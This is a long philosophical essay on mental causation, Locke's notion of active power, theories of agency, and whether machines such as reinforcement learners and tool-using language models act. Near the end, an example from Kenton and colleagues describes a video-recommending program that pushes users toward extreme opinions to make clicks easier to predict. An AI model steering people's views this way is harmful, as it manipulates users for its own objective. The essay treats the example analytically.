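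Suppose neuroscientists have catalogued a hundred firing patterns. Patterns 1 to 60 occur when a woman intends to bend her finger, and patterns 61 to 100 when she intends to keep it still. Pattern 7 occurs, and her finger bends. It would also have bent if pattern 8 had occurred instead, but not if pattern 70 had. So the bending depended on her intending to bend her finger, not on the pattern being exactly number 7. Similarly, when a doorman who admits anyone over 18 lets in a woman of 43, being 43 is sufficient to get in, but being over 18 makes the difference.

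Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, concludes that a property can supervene on another without being identical to it and still have effects. If he is right, a sufficient neural cause does not exclude a mental one, so premise 4 is false.

Critics answer that the test cannot be carried out. To find out whether the intention makes a difference of its own, we should change it while holding fixed the movement's other possible causes, including the firing pattern. But if the intention supervenes on the pattern, we cannot change the intention without changing the pattern. Woodward replies that we should not try to hold fixed something that the intention depends on in this non-causal way. That seems reasonable, since we can find out what a ball's speed does even though we cannot change it while holding fixed the speeds of all its atoms. But the critics can say that Woodward's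 revised test no longer distinguishes an intention that does something from one that merely accompanies the neurons' firing.

Alexander Gebharter made the complaint more exact with causal Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which facts still carry information about an effect once we know others. Let F be the finger's bending, I the intention and N the exact firing pattern. Then

P(F | N and I) = P(F | N),

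so once we know the pattern, learning the intention tells us nothing more. But the equation would hold whatever intentions do, simply because the pattern already settles what the intention is. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) treats Gebharter's argument as a serious challenge to replies like Woodward's, because interventionism relies on such networks for its own foundations. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, set out what they consider the strongest version yet, and also look for a way to overcome it by making supervenience a matter of probability. *Exclusion Excluded* comes down on Woodward's side about premise 4, but finds that the best version of interventionism reaches this result only by exposing a weakness in the theory.

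Kim's deeper complaint is that a real cause must produce its effect, not just make a difference to it. But if producing means passing on energy or momentum, Schaffer's point about muscles counts against Kim as well. N does not produce the contraction in that sense, so Kim could hardly rule out the intention as a cause on the ground that N produces the contraction. Kim would need an idea of production that includes removing an obstacle but still excludes intentions, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

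Woodward's reply may well show that an intention is a cause, but it does not explain how the intention moves the body, which is what Elisabeth asked Descartes to explain. Malebranche's demons also pass Woodward's test, because the body would have gone the other way if they had willed differently, even though on Malebranche's account God does all the moving.

### Whether the two gaps are alike

Science does not explain why the basic laws behind a collision hold or why bodies conform to them. Explaining the finger's movement relies on the same laws, since nerves and muscles are made of atoms, but it also leaves open how the intention is related to the firing pattern.

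Leibniz illustrated this second gap with a mill. He wrote that if a machine could think and feel, we could imagine it enlarged to the size of a mill and walk around inside, but we would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Pushing was his example of something we can follow but that still does not explain a mind.

Schaffer (2017), in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, denies that the link between brain states and experiences is special. He argues that even the seemingly obvious step from two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom to a water molecule needs a principle about when parts form a whole. Some philosophers hold that atoms never make up anything and that there are only the atoms. Schaffer thinks this view is probably wrong, but he finds no contradiction in it. He compares the principle to the law of nature that links a rock's blow to a window's shattering.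 On his view, a further principle links brain states to experiences, and it should trouble us no more than a law does.

Sassarini's *No Ground to Bridge the Gap* names Joseph Levine and David Chalmers among the philosophers Schaffer was arguing against. Levine and Chalmers hold that we can see why atoms arranged a certain way make water, but not why neurons arranged a certain way should make anyone feel anything. Some critics accept that there are gaps everywhere but still think this one is different, and they seem to have a point. Someone who doubts that the atoms form a molecule disagrees with a chemist about how many things there are, but expects the same stuff to boil at the same temperature. The question of why a firing pattern comes with a feeling, however, is about something that isn't in the description of the neurons.

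The two gaps also differ in structure. A law of collision links an earlier event to a later one, and we can trace what happens in between, down to the squeezing of the steel. An intention and the pattern it depends on exist at the same time, so there may be no process between them to trace. Schaffer allows for this difference by distinguishing principles of dependence from laws of cause and effect. But it means that better instruments might not help us understand how an intention depends on its pattern, although they have helped us learn much about collisions and nerves.

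Part of the second gap may be something neuroscientists just haven't discovered yet. An intention to bend a finger steers the movement, corrects it if something gets in the way, and ends once the finger has bent. Neuroscientists could find a brain state that does all this, and implants that read intended movements from the cortex are a start. If an intention is nothing more than such a state, only the basic laws remain unexplained, as with the balls. If it also includes what it is like to mean to do something, physicists could explain every collision completely and still not know why pattern 7 feels like deciding.

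## What makes something the source of an action

Suppose neuroscientists found out how a woman's intention to bend her finger is related to the firing of her neurons. They could then say how the movement came about, but we could still ask whether she bent her finger or whether it bent because of things that had happened to her. This is roughly the difference Locke draws with his strict sense of active power, which a thing has only if it begins a change and doesn't just pass one on. To use the distinction, we need a way to tell which things begin changes and which only pass them on.

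### A leaf on a pond

In *Locke, Active Power, and a Puzzle about Ascription*, Wood (2023) argues that Locke can say what counts as a cause but not which causes are active. Locke defines a cause broadly, as whatever makes something else begin to be. We call heat the cause of melting because wax regularly becomes fluid when we heat it. On Wood's reading, we likewise have no better reason to call the will a cause than that our limbs usually move when we will them to.

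J. D. Mabbott took Locke to hold that when a man decides to move his arm and it moves, he can know without repeated experience that the two are necessarily connected. Wood replies that Locke's example of a necessary connection is the triangle, whose angles equal two right angles whatever God wishes. Locke thought, however, that God had linked volitions to movements by an arbitrary decision. He also said that if experience did not convince us that thought moves bodies, we would never discover it by considering the things themselves.

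Suppose the wind carries a leaf onto a pond and the water ripples. The leaf is a cause by Locke's standard, but it isn't active, because it moved only as the wind moved it. Regularity doesn't reveal this difference, since ripples follow leaves as reliably as they follow a hand dipped in the water. So Locke's theory doesn't rule out that the mind, like the leaf, is a cause without being active. Wood calls this the "ascription puzzle". For all Locke can show, active power may belong to God alone, to God and some created things, or to God and all created things.

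Locke considered the possibility that only God has active power. In a draft of 1685 he wrote that creatures can undergo change but "have not in themselves an active power to produce it", and then crossed the passage out. R. M. Mattern, who wrote about the drafts in 1980, thinks Locke crossed it out because he rejected the view. Wood suspects Locke was just uncomfortable about stating it so starkly.

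Mattern argues that Locke came to use "active power" more narrowly, to mean the capacity to do something by one's own choice. If so, there is no puzzle about minds, because anyone who chooses is active by definition. Wood objects that Locke used human willing as a convenient example and did not mean to restrict active power to things that exert it consciously. Even if Mattern has read Locke correctly, we would know that a man who chooses is active in her sense, but not whether his choosing began anything or only passed on the effects of his appetite and upbringing.

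Antonia LoLordo, in *Locke's Moral Man* (2012), holds that for Locke only spirits can be original sources of motion. She also thinks that when we reflect on our own willing, we literally observe one thing producing another, and so can be certain we have active power. Wood doubts that this solves the puzzle but leaves his reasons for another occasion. One reason might be Locke's own remark to Limborch about the paralytic, which suggests that we do not observe this when we move a limb. LoLordo could appeal to thinking instead, since Locke also counts calling up an idea by choice as an active power. But the same difficulty arises when someone tries to recall a name and fails.

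### Moving out of the sun

In section 72 of *Of Power*, Locke comes close to giving a test. Some things we call agents receive their motion or thought "purely from without", and so have only a passive power. In other cases the agent "puts itself into action by its own power", which is properly active power. He warns that grammar can mislead us, since "I see the moon" has an active verb even though a man who sees the moon only receives ideas of light and roundness. When he turns his eyes away, or moves his body out of the sunbeams, he is properly active, because he puts himself into that motion by his own choice.

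The man presumably moves out of the sunbeams because he is too hot. In section 31, Locke says that the most pressing uneasiness usually determines the will, and he counts all bodily pain and discomfort as uneasiness. So the sun heats the man's skin, the heat makes him uneasy, the uneasiness determines his will, and he moves. Locke's own example of proper activity therefore seems to start with something the man received from outside.

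In section 29, Locke first says that the mind determines the will, or that the agent itself does so by using its power in a particular way. He brings in uneasiness only for readers who go on to ask what moves the mind. He could have refused to answer them, as a believer in agent causation might, but he thought their question was fair.

Locke's other reply, in section 48, is that we can usually suspend a desire while we consider whether satisfying it would be good for us. He calls this the source of all liberty. The man in the sun might stay where he is and ask himself whether it is worth getting up. Unlike balls, people do this. But if the man suspends his desire because he is afraid of waking the baby on his lap, his fear is another uneasiness. If nothing made him suspend it, the suspension began without an earlier cause, and Locke never says that this happens.

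The word "purely" may help more. The struck ball's motion comes entirely from the cue, whereas the man's movement also depends on what he is like, since a lizard on the same wall would have stayed. But a gunpowder explosion also depends on what the powder is like, since the same spark has no effect on sand. If this kind of dependence were enough for active power, gunpowder would have it too.

### Two watches

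When Locke defended the powers of creatures against occasionalism, he seems to have wanted less than active power in the strict sense. In 1693 he wrote some remarks on the books of John Norris, an English clergyman who had adopted Malebranche's views. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Norris*, the two men had recently fallen out because Locke suspected Norris of opening a letter entrusted to him.)

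Priarolo (2021), in *Rethinking Occasionalism*, quotes the main passage, in which Locke asks which of two watchmakers shows the more perfect power. The first makes a watch that goes and strikes "by the fit contrivance of the parts" after he has taken his hands away. The second makes a watch whose hand only reminds him of the hour, so he has to strike the bell himself. Norris's God resembles the second. Locke also asks why God would have made the eye and the ear so intricate if he puts colours and sounds into our minds directly and needs only the presence of an object as the occasion.

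Wood points out that even the better watch is passive, since somebody had to make it and set it going. He concludes that Locke objected to occasionalism because it takes away creatures' passive power as well as their active power, so that a ball can't even receive a push and pass it on. On this reading, Locke was not insisting that creatures have active power.

Locke's remark that Norris's view turns the thoughts and wills of men into an "irresistible fatal necessity" is hard to fit into this reading. Priarolo connects the remark with responsibility, since if God produces every thought, he also produces the blasphemous ones. She thinks Locke rejected occasionalism mostly on moral and religious grounds and could never be sure he had refuted it, because experience shows us changes but not the powers behind them. Wood suggests that Locke could have accepted a thoroughly passive account of human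 action, as long as God only set the world in motion and did not directly cause each action. But it isn't obvious why actions that follow from that first motion would be any less necessary than actions God causes directly.

But when the better watch strikes twelve, its own wheels and springs explain the striking, while in the other watch the maker uses them only to know when to make it strike. So a thing can be the source of an event in a modest sense if its own workings explain the event, even if it didn't begin anything. Philosophers of action still disagree about whether some version of this modest sense is enough for acting, or whether an agent must begin something.

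### An uncaused beginning

Believers in agent causation, such as Reid and Chisholm, take Locke's word "beginning" literally. They think an agent brings about some change that no earlier event caused. Their best argument is that otherwise everything is like the leaf, moved by something else. The cue moved the ball, the player's arm moved the cue, his desire to win moved his arm, and his father's boasting gave him the desire. If the player himself started nothing, it is hard to see why we should pick him out as the active one.

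But an event with no sufficient earlier cause need not be anyone's action. As far as physicists know, nothing determines when a uranium atom decays, but its decay isn't an action. So the defender has to add that the agent caused the change. The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), describes a case that suggests this addition doesn't help much. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and she tells the truth, though nothing earlier determined that she would. God then returns the world to its state a minute before her choice and lets it run again, a thousand times. If she lies in about half the replays, what she does in any one of them seems to be a matter of chance, even if we say each time that she caused it.

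A defender of agent causation can answer that Alice may control a choice even if her choices would show a pattern like that of coin tosses. This may be right, but it doesn't explain what her control consists in. Agent causation also doesn't give us a practical way to solve Wood's puzzle, because nobody can observe that an event in a man's brain had no earlier cause.

### The power to refrain

The British philosopher Helen Steward, in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), holds that to act is to settle something, such as whether and when one's arm will move. An agent can settle this only if it is still open, so the agent must be able to refrain. Steward applies this to many animals as well as to people. She concludes that if determinism were true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fixed everything that happens, there would be no actions.

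Her view fits what people assume when they deliberate. A woman considering whether to sign a letter assumes that the outcome is up to her. If the facts before her birth had already fixed that outcome, she would seem to be discovering it rather than deciding it.

An example of Locke's counts against requiring a power to refrain. People carry a sleeping man into a room with someone he longs to see, and lock the door. He wakes up and stays gladly. Locke thinks he stays voluntarily, although he couldn't have left. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case about decisions. A man called Black wants Jones to do something, and will interfere if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones seems to have acted, although he couldn't have avoided doing what Black wanted. Steward can reply that if Black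 had interfered, by working Jones's brain for instance, the resulting movement would not have been Jones's action. So Jones could still have refrained from acting, even if he couldn't have prevented the movement.

It is harder to say what "could have refrained" means. If it means that she might have refrained even if everything up to that moment had been exactly the same, then proof of determinism would show that nobody has ever signed a letter. Steward accepts this and thinks we should give up determinism, but many philosophers find it easier to believe that people sign letters whether or not determinism is true. If it means only that she would have refrained had she chosen to, we can often check whether this is true, but it doesn't show that anything began with her. Locke understood liberty in this second way. He says that when his hand rests because he wills it to, he is free, since the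 hand would move if he willed that instead.

### Causation by the agent's own reasons

Locke also says, near the end of the chapter, that a man could not be free if anything determined his will except "his own desire, guided by his own judgment". Here he is looking for a movement with the right sort of cause, not one without an earlier cause. *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, made a related idea standard. On his account, a person acts for a reason when her desire for something and her belief that an action would help her get it together cause that action.

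Davidson's best argument is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. A woman who signs a letter of resignation may have a better job waiting and also dislike her employer, yet sign only because of the new job. Davidson thought the natural explanation of this "because" was that one reason caused her to sign and the other did not. If he is right, Locke's uneasiness does not threaten the man's agency, because the discomfort that gets him out of the sun is his own reason for moving, and a movement that his own reason causes is his action.

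Davidson himself described the best-known difficulty in *Freedom to Act* (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to fail, but he didn't let go intentionally. So the reasons have to cause the movement in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

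J. David Velleman, another American philosopher, complained in 1992 that the agent disappears from accounts like this. In them, reasons cause an intention and the intention causes a movement, while the person is just the place where these events happen. His desires then move him rather as the wind moves the leaf. Davidson's defenders can answer that a person isn't something extra that has to push alongside his own desires and judgments, any more than Locke's better watch has to help its wheels. This seems a good answer as long as the desires really are his own, but it is less satisfying for an addict who hates the craving that sends him out to buy the drug.

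### Guidance

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action when the person is guiding it as it takes place. He thought accounts like Davidson's were wrong to explain what makes a movement an action by its earlier causes. On his view, the climber didn't let go, because he was not guiding his hands when they opened, whatever had made them open.

Guidance doesn't require constant adjustment. Frankfurt gives the example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver may be satisfied with its speed and direction and change nothing, but he still controls the car because he is ready to steer or brake if he needs to.

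Frankfurt also wanted his account of action to cover creatures that may have no reasons in Davidson's sense. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider isn't walking. We can see this difference without deciding whether spiders have beliefs, and this is probably the best reason to think that guidance has something to do with acting.

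Frankfurt's main difficulty is to distinguish what an agent guides from what a mechanism inside the agent guides. A man's pupils widen as the light fades, and something in him controls how far they widen, but he doesn't widen them. Frankfurt might say that a creature guides a movement when much of what it perceives and needs can affect that movement. A spider can turn aside for a twig or stop when a wasp comes near, whereas a pupil responds to very little. But this is a difference of degree, and Frankfurt would still have to say how much is enough.

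### The same cases under each criterion

Maria Alvarez and John Hyman, in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), use the word "agent" much more broadly. They count acid that dissolves metal as an agent because it changes something else. Locke sometimes writes this way too, as when he says that agents with no thought or volition are "in everything necessary agents". By this standard, the ball that moves another ball and the leaf that disturbs the pond are also agents. Alvarez and Hyman have a point, since it would be strange to deny that acid does anything to metal. But their view leaves open what a person who signs a letter does that acid doesn't. The table compares what the four criteria imply about this in six cases.

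| Case | Uncaused beginning | Power to refrain | Own reasons | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A struck ball moves another ball | No | No | No | No |
| A wind-blown leaf disturbs a pond | No | No | No | No |
| A thermostat turns on the heating | No | No | No | It regulates the room, but it is doubtful that this counts |
| A spider walks | Unknown | Perhaps | Doubtful | Yes |
| A sleepwalker goes downstairs | Unknown | Doubtful | Probably not | Partly |
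| A person signs a letter | Unknown | Yes, unless earlier events settled it | Yes | Yes |

The criteria give the same result for the ball and the leaf. Their results differ most for the spider and the sleepwalker, which are also the cases people are unsure about.

Looking for an uncaused beginning doesn't help us tell which living things act. We know enough about balls and thermostats to be fairly confident that nothing they do begins uncaused, but nobody knows this about a spider or a person. This doesn't refute agent causation, which could be true even if we can't tell who acts. But our everyday judgment that the person signed the letter and the leaf merely blew about must have some other basis.

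A sleepwalker goes around a chair and keeps to the stairs, so he has some control over where he is going. But he may also walk out into the snow in his pyjamas, which would matter to him if he were awake. Guidance can come in degrees, so it describes his case better than a yes-or-no criterion does. Davidson's followers could say that he has a dream reason for going downstairs, though it would be hard to find out whether he does.

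A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so it corrects errors as the spider does. Defenders of guidance can reply that the thermostat responds to only one quantity in one way, or that nothing is good or bad for it, whereas a spider that walks badly may starve. The second reply would also rule out an artificial system that responds flexibly to many things but for which nothing is good or bad, while the first would not.

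### Acting freely and being responsible

Locke distinguishes acting voluntarily from acting freely. A man in a locked room may stay voluntarily, but he isn't free, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to. For Locke, a man is free only if he wills what he does and could do the opposite if he willed that. A tennis ball isn't free, because it doesn't think or will anything.

Whether the source of an action is also responsible for it is a separate question. A spider's walking may be fully its own action without the spider being responsible for where it goes. If someone points a gun at the woman with the letter, she has a good reason to sign and she guides the pen, but few people would say that she signs freely or blame her for it. A person can also be responsible without doing anything at the time. If a man forgets to set his handbrake and his car rolls down the hill while he is in a shop,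 the damage is his fault.

This weakens Chisholm's argument for agent causation, which started from responsibility. Even if responsibility requires agent causation, acting might require much less, since a creature might act without being responsible for anything. Steward's argument avoids this weakness because she starts from what acting involves.

Active power in Locke's strict sense is something else, the power to begin a motion. If uneasiness determines the will, a woman may sign a letter for her own reasons and guide every stroke of the pen without beginning the motion in this sense. So even if the mind is ultimately passive, as Wood thinks Locke must allow, it would not follow that she is just like a leaf blown across a pond, which does not correct its course when the wind takes it away from the bank.

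### Which criteria need the manner of operation

Our ignorance of how a thought moves a body matters more for some of the criteria than for others. To say that a movement had no earlier cause, or that the agent could have refrained from it, we need to know whether anything earlier had already settled whether it would happen, not how willing works. We may be just as ignorant of that, and might remain so even if we could explain how intentions move muscles.

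Davidson's criterion depends on how a desire and a belief lead to a movement. A climber who deliberately lets go of a rope and one whose hands fail him may have the same desire and belief, but these led to the movement in different ways. Until someone can describe the right way for them to lead to it, we can recognise clear cases but can't fully state the criterion. That description wouldn't have to explain why the basic laws of nature hold, so psychologists and physiologists might be able to provide it.

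We can test for guidance to some extent without knowing how it works. If the spider is guiding its own legs and we put a twig in front of it, it will change its steps to get over the twig. If the boy is working the legs without looking, he will keep pulling the strings in the same pattern. But we can't tell just from seeing a movement correct itself whether the creature is guiding it or, as with the pupils, some mechanism inside the creature is. To tell, we would have to know how the creature's parts work together.

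## Whether artificial systems act or are only moved

People have disagreed about whether machines act since before anyone built a computer, even though engineers usually know how a machine's parts work together far better than biologists know how a spider's do. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

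### The piano string and the atomic pile

Lovelace thought the engine could do more than add numbers. It was to run on punched cards, like those that controlled the patterns in Jacquard's loom, and she explained how it would take one of two courses depending on the result of an earlier step. She thought it might even compose elaborate music, if somebody could express the rules of harmony in a form it could work on. She also stressed that it could find answers nobody had already worked out. When she denied that it originates anything, she meant that a person has to supply the operations and their order, and that the cards then "compel the mechanism to act".

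In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) answered the complaint that machines never do anything new by saying that nobody can be certain his own original work didn't grow out of what he was taught. To the complaint that machines never surprise us, he answered that they often surprised him, because a person can know a machine's rules without knowing everything that follows from them. He was right about this, but a surprise shows only that the onlooker didn't foresee what would happen, as when a novice at billiards is surprised by where the balls go.

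Turing later compared a machine to a piano string. Someone puts an idea into it, it responds for a while, and then it goes quiet, as the string does after the hammer strikes. He contrasted this with an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough one the disturbance keeps growing. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, then one neutron gives rise to a total, counting itself, of

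1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is less than 1.

If each neutron produces k new neutrons on average, a chain started by one neutron contains an average of 2 neutrons in total when k is 0.5, and 10 when k is 0.9. But when k is 1.1, the hundredth generation alone contains nearly 14,000 on average. Turing thought that most human minds are below the critical point of k = 1, since an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether anyone could make a machine that did the same.

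This is the dispute over borrowed motion again. Turing's piano string is like Locke's struck ball, which only passes on what it received, and his atomic pile is like Watts's gunpowder, in which a small cause releases a large store. A "supercritical" machine would put out far more than anyone had put in, but that wouldn't show that it had begun anything. Turing did not claim much for the comparison, and counted it among his "recitations tending to produce belief".

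Turing's better reply to Lovelace concerns learning. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, and he noted that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Engineers now make language models, the programs behind chatbots, in roughly this way. They don't write the rules by which a model answers a question, and often can't say what those rules are. In that sense, the model does things nobody knew how to order it to do. Someone who agrees with Lovelace can still say that whatever the model learned came from its training.

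### The argument from designed origins

We can state this last point as a general argument that machines are only moved:

1. A thing acts only if it begins a change, and does not just pass on what it received from elsewhere.
2. Everything that goes into a machine's output came from elsewhere. Engineers designed it, other people wrote the text it learned from, a user typed the request, and a power station supplied the electricity.
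3. So a machine never acts.

But we could write a similar list for a woman who signs a letter of resignation. Her genes came from her parents, other people taught her to write, her employer's behaviour made her want to leave, and her breakfast supplied the energy. If these outside origins don't stop her from acting, outside origins alone don't stop a machine from acting either. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) includes outside influence in its account of what an agent is. On this account, things can be up to an agent, but a changing set of factors always influences what can be up to it.

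A defender of the argument could answer, as Helen Steward would, that the woman adds something no earlier event had settled. A computer seems to fail her test, since engineers build computers so that the same program with the same input gives the same result. Turing recommended including a random element in a learning machine, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, though the random numbers generally come from a predictable calculation. An engineer could replace them with numbers from a truly random source, such as radioactive decay, but that would hardly make the machine an agent. The uncaused beginning would have to be the machine's own, and it is as hard to say what that means for machines as for people.

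Another possible difference is that someone made the machine to do what it does, whereas nobody made the woman so that she would resign. The philosopher Alfred Mele described a case in *Free Will and Luck* (2006) that helps to test whether this matters. In a world where earlier events determine everything, a goddess called Diana puts together a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a certain deed thirty years later. Ernie thinks it over and does the deed. Philosophers disagree about whether he does it freely or deserves blame for it, but it is hard to deny that he does it. So a thing may still act even if its designer's plan makes it unfree.

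Whether somebody controls the system while it is running seems to matter more. A surgeon who moves a robotic arm with a joystick is doing the cutting herself, just as the boy with the strings is moving the spider's legs. Nobody steers a robotic vacuum cleaner around a room, although people designed it and somebody switched it on. The vacuum cleaner is like the better of Locke's two watches, which strikes because of its own wheels and springs. It may still be passive in Locke's strict sense, but Locke could not rule out that people are too.

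### Will, feeling and reward

A different argument is that machines lack will or consciousness, wherever their motion comes from. Reid would have said that a thing with no will has no active power. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, said in 1949 that we could not agree that a machine equals a brain until the machine wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt.

Turing replied to Jefferson that if we can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, then we can be sure another man thinks only by being that man. We avoid this problem by the "polite convention that everyone thinks", and Turing expected Jefferson to apply it to a machine that could discuss its sonnet sensibly. This argument is less persuasive now than it was in 1950, because a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings and could produce suitable remarks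 about its own whether or not it had any. We have no such reason to discount another person's report of a toothache.

Perhaps we can know whether a machine acts without knowing whether it feels anything. Most of us would say that spiders walk, though we have never decided whether they are conscious. Turing described simple child machines that learn from signals he called punishments and rewards. A punishment makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward makes it more likely to. He noted that this does not presuppose any feelings. Engineers now call a more developed form of this method reinforcement learning.

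Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for a minimal sort of agency. One reason to think so is that such a system produces an output because similar outputs led to reward in the past, whereas a rolling ball has effects but doesn't roll because rolling has had good results. Butlin also thinks that some of these systems can do something we might reasonably call acting for reasons, because they use a model of their surroundings to work out what would follow from each possible action, as a chess program does when it looks several moves ahead.

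One can object that a reward is only a number that engineers have set the system to increase, and that nothing is good or bad for the system itself, as with a thermostat. That may be a good reason not to worry about the system's welfare, but it does not by itself show that the system does nothing. Reid's argument from will does not quite show this either, since a being might conceivably will things without ever being better or worse off.

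Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), describes a system's agency by a profile of five dimensions instead of classing the system simply as an agent or not. The dimensions are how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how much it can directly affect the world, how well it can plan for the long term, and whether it can act for reasons. A chess program plans well but affects only a board, while a thermostat affects a real room but doesn't plan, so it would be pointless to ask which is more of an agent overall. Dung's profile describes such cases better than a yes or no would, but it leaves open how much of each ability a system needs before we should say that it acted.

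### If its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) suggest that an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. This test requires no view about feelings. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

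Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise it is in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

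and if it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and give the mouse enough trials to discover this. The two probabilities change places, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The experimenters can find out what the mouse is aiming at by changing what its choices lead to and seeing whether it chooses differently.

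A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater it controls with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room gets cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. Its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat on its own is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

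Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by reinforcement. Suppose engineers train a controller to keep a room warm by rewarding it when the temperature is right, and then freeze it so that it stops learning. With a cooler attached, the controller makes the same mistake as the thermostat. If the engineers trained it again with the cooler, it would learn to do the opposite. So only the training process adapts to the change. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them. This is rather close to Lovelace's view of the Analytical Engine, but they offer a way to check it.

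This need not be true of every trained controller. Engineers could train one in thousands of simulated rooms, some with heaters and some with coolers, so that it has to find out which it has by switching the machine on and measuring the temperature. If someone then replaced a real heater with a cooler, the controller could correct itself within minutes, without an engineer's help or further training. The controller itself would have adapted, even though the engineers made it able to, as parents and teachers make children able to do many things.

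Animals don't always pass the test either. Many moths circle a lamp until they are exhausted, however badly this turns out for them. Natural selection might eventually produce moths that ignore lamps, much as a designer might rewire a thermostat. Yet a moth that circles lamps may adjust well when the wind blows it off course on its way to a flower. So the test seems to apply to particular behaviours, and a creature or a machine might pass it for some and fail it for others.

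The test can also distinguish what a system aims at from what it merely causes. A program that recommends videos may push users towards extreme opinions, which are easier to predict and so make it easier to get clicks. If the program would choose different videos when opinions responded to them differently, it is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way; otherwise, the change in opinions is a side effect. Some researchers had hoped to prevent such influence by rewarding the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers build the model from records of how users behaved, the program's choices may still depend on how its recommendations change people.

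### Whether agency depends on how we describe a system

Kenton and colleagues admit that their results depend on which variables an investigator includes. If the model omits a real decision, the things that decision directly affects will look like decisions instead. The results also depend on the level of detail. One common design for learning machines has an "actor" part that chooses actions and a "critic" part that predicts how much reward they will bring. In a detailed description, the test identifies two agents, an actor whose only goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly and a critic whose only goal is to predict accurately. In a coarser description, it identifies one agent whose goal is to get reward.

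Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a general conclusion from observations like these. They take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in order to reach the goal. They then argue that whether a thing meets any of these conditions depends on choices that we have to make first, which together they call a reference frame:

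- We can draw the boundary of a thermostat around the sensor alone, or include the heater. A man with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- Whether a thing is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model, as Kenton and colleagues found.
- We can attribute a goal to anything that produces an output. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, and that a rock wants to roll downhill.
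- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, and not adaptive if only a change of rule does.

The controller that detects whether it is connected to a heater or a cooler shows how the last of these can matter. Its behaviour changes with what it detects, even though its program stays the same.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of an action with a wrecking ball that knocks over a wall. They say the wall is not the source, because the action and its energy originated in the ball and its operator, whereas a bird is the source of its own flapping. But energy is a poor guide here. The bird got its energy from food, and a tall wall releases energy of its own when it falls under its weight after the ball knocks it off balance. Their point about the choice of causes doesn't depend on this example.

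Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. The speed of a colliding ball also depends on the observer, yet each observer can work out what the others will measure. Abel and colleagues don't yet have such rules for moving between frames, and they leave the formal definition of a frame and the principles for choosing one to later work. They do mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we should treat something as having goals when it is useful to do so. Saying that the mouse wants the cheese helps us predict what it will do when we move the cheese, whereas saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. If we choose frames by what they let us predict, then whether the mouse counts as an agent depends a good deal on how it behaves.

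### A language model that uses tools

Suppose a firm's software sends some customers two copies of every invoice, and the firm asks an AI agent to fix it. The systems engineers now call agents are usually language models connected to other programs in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Here the agent reads the code, makes a change and runs a test. The test fails, so the agent tries something else, and it stops when the test passes.

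There is no evidence that any event in this process is uncaused. Whether the system could have refrained depends, as it does with people, on what "could have" means. Given exactly the same text, program and random numbers, it would normally write the same commands. But if the firm had asked only for a diagnosis, the system would probably have made no changes, and language models do sometimes decline requests. This resembles the liberty Locke described when he said that his resting hand would move if he willed it to, except that it isn't clear what in the model would count as willing.

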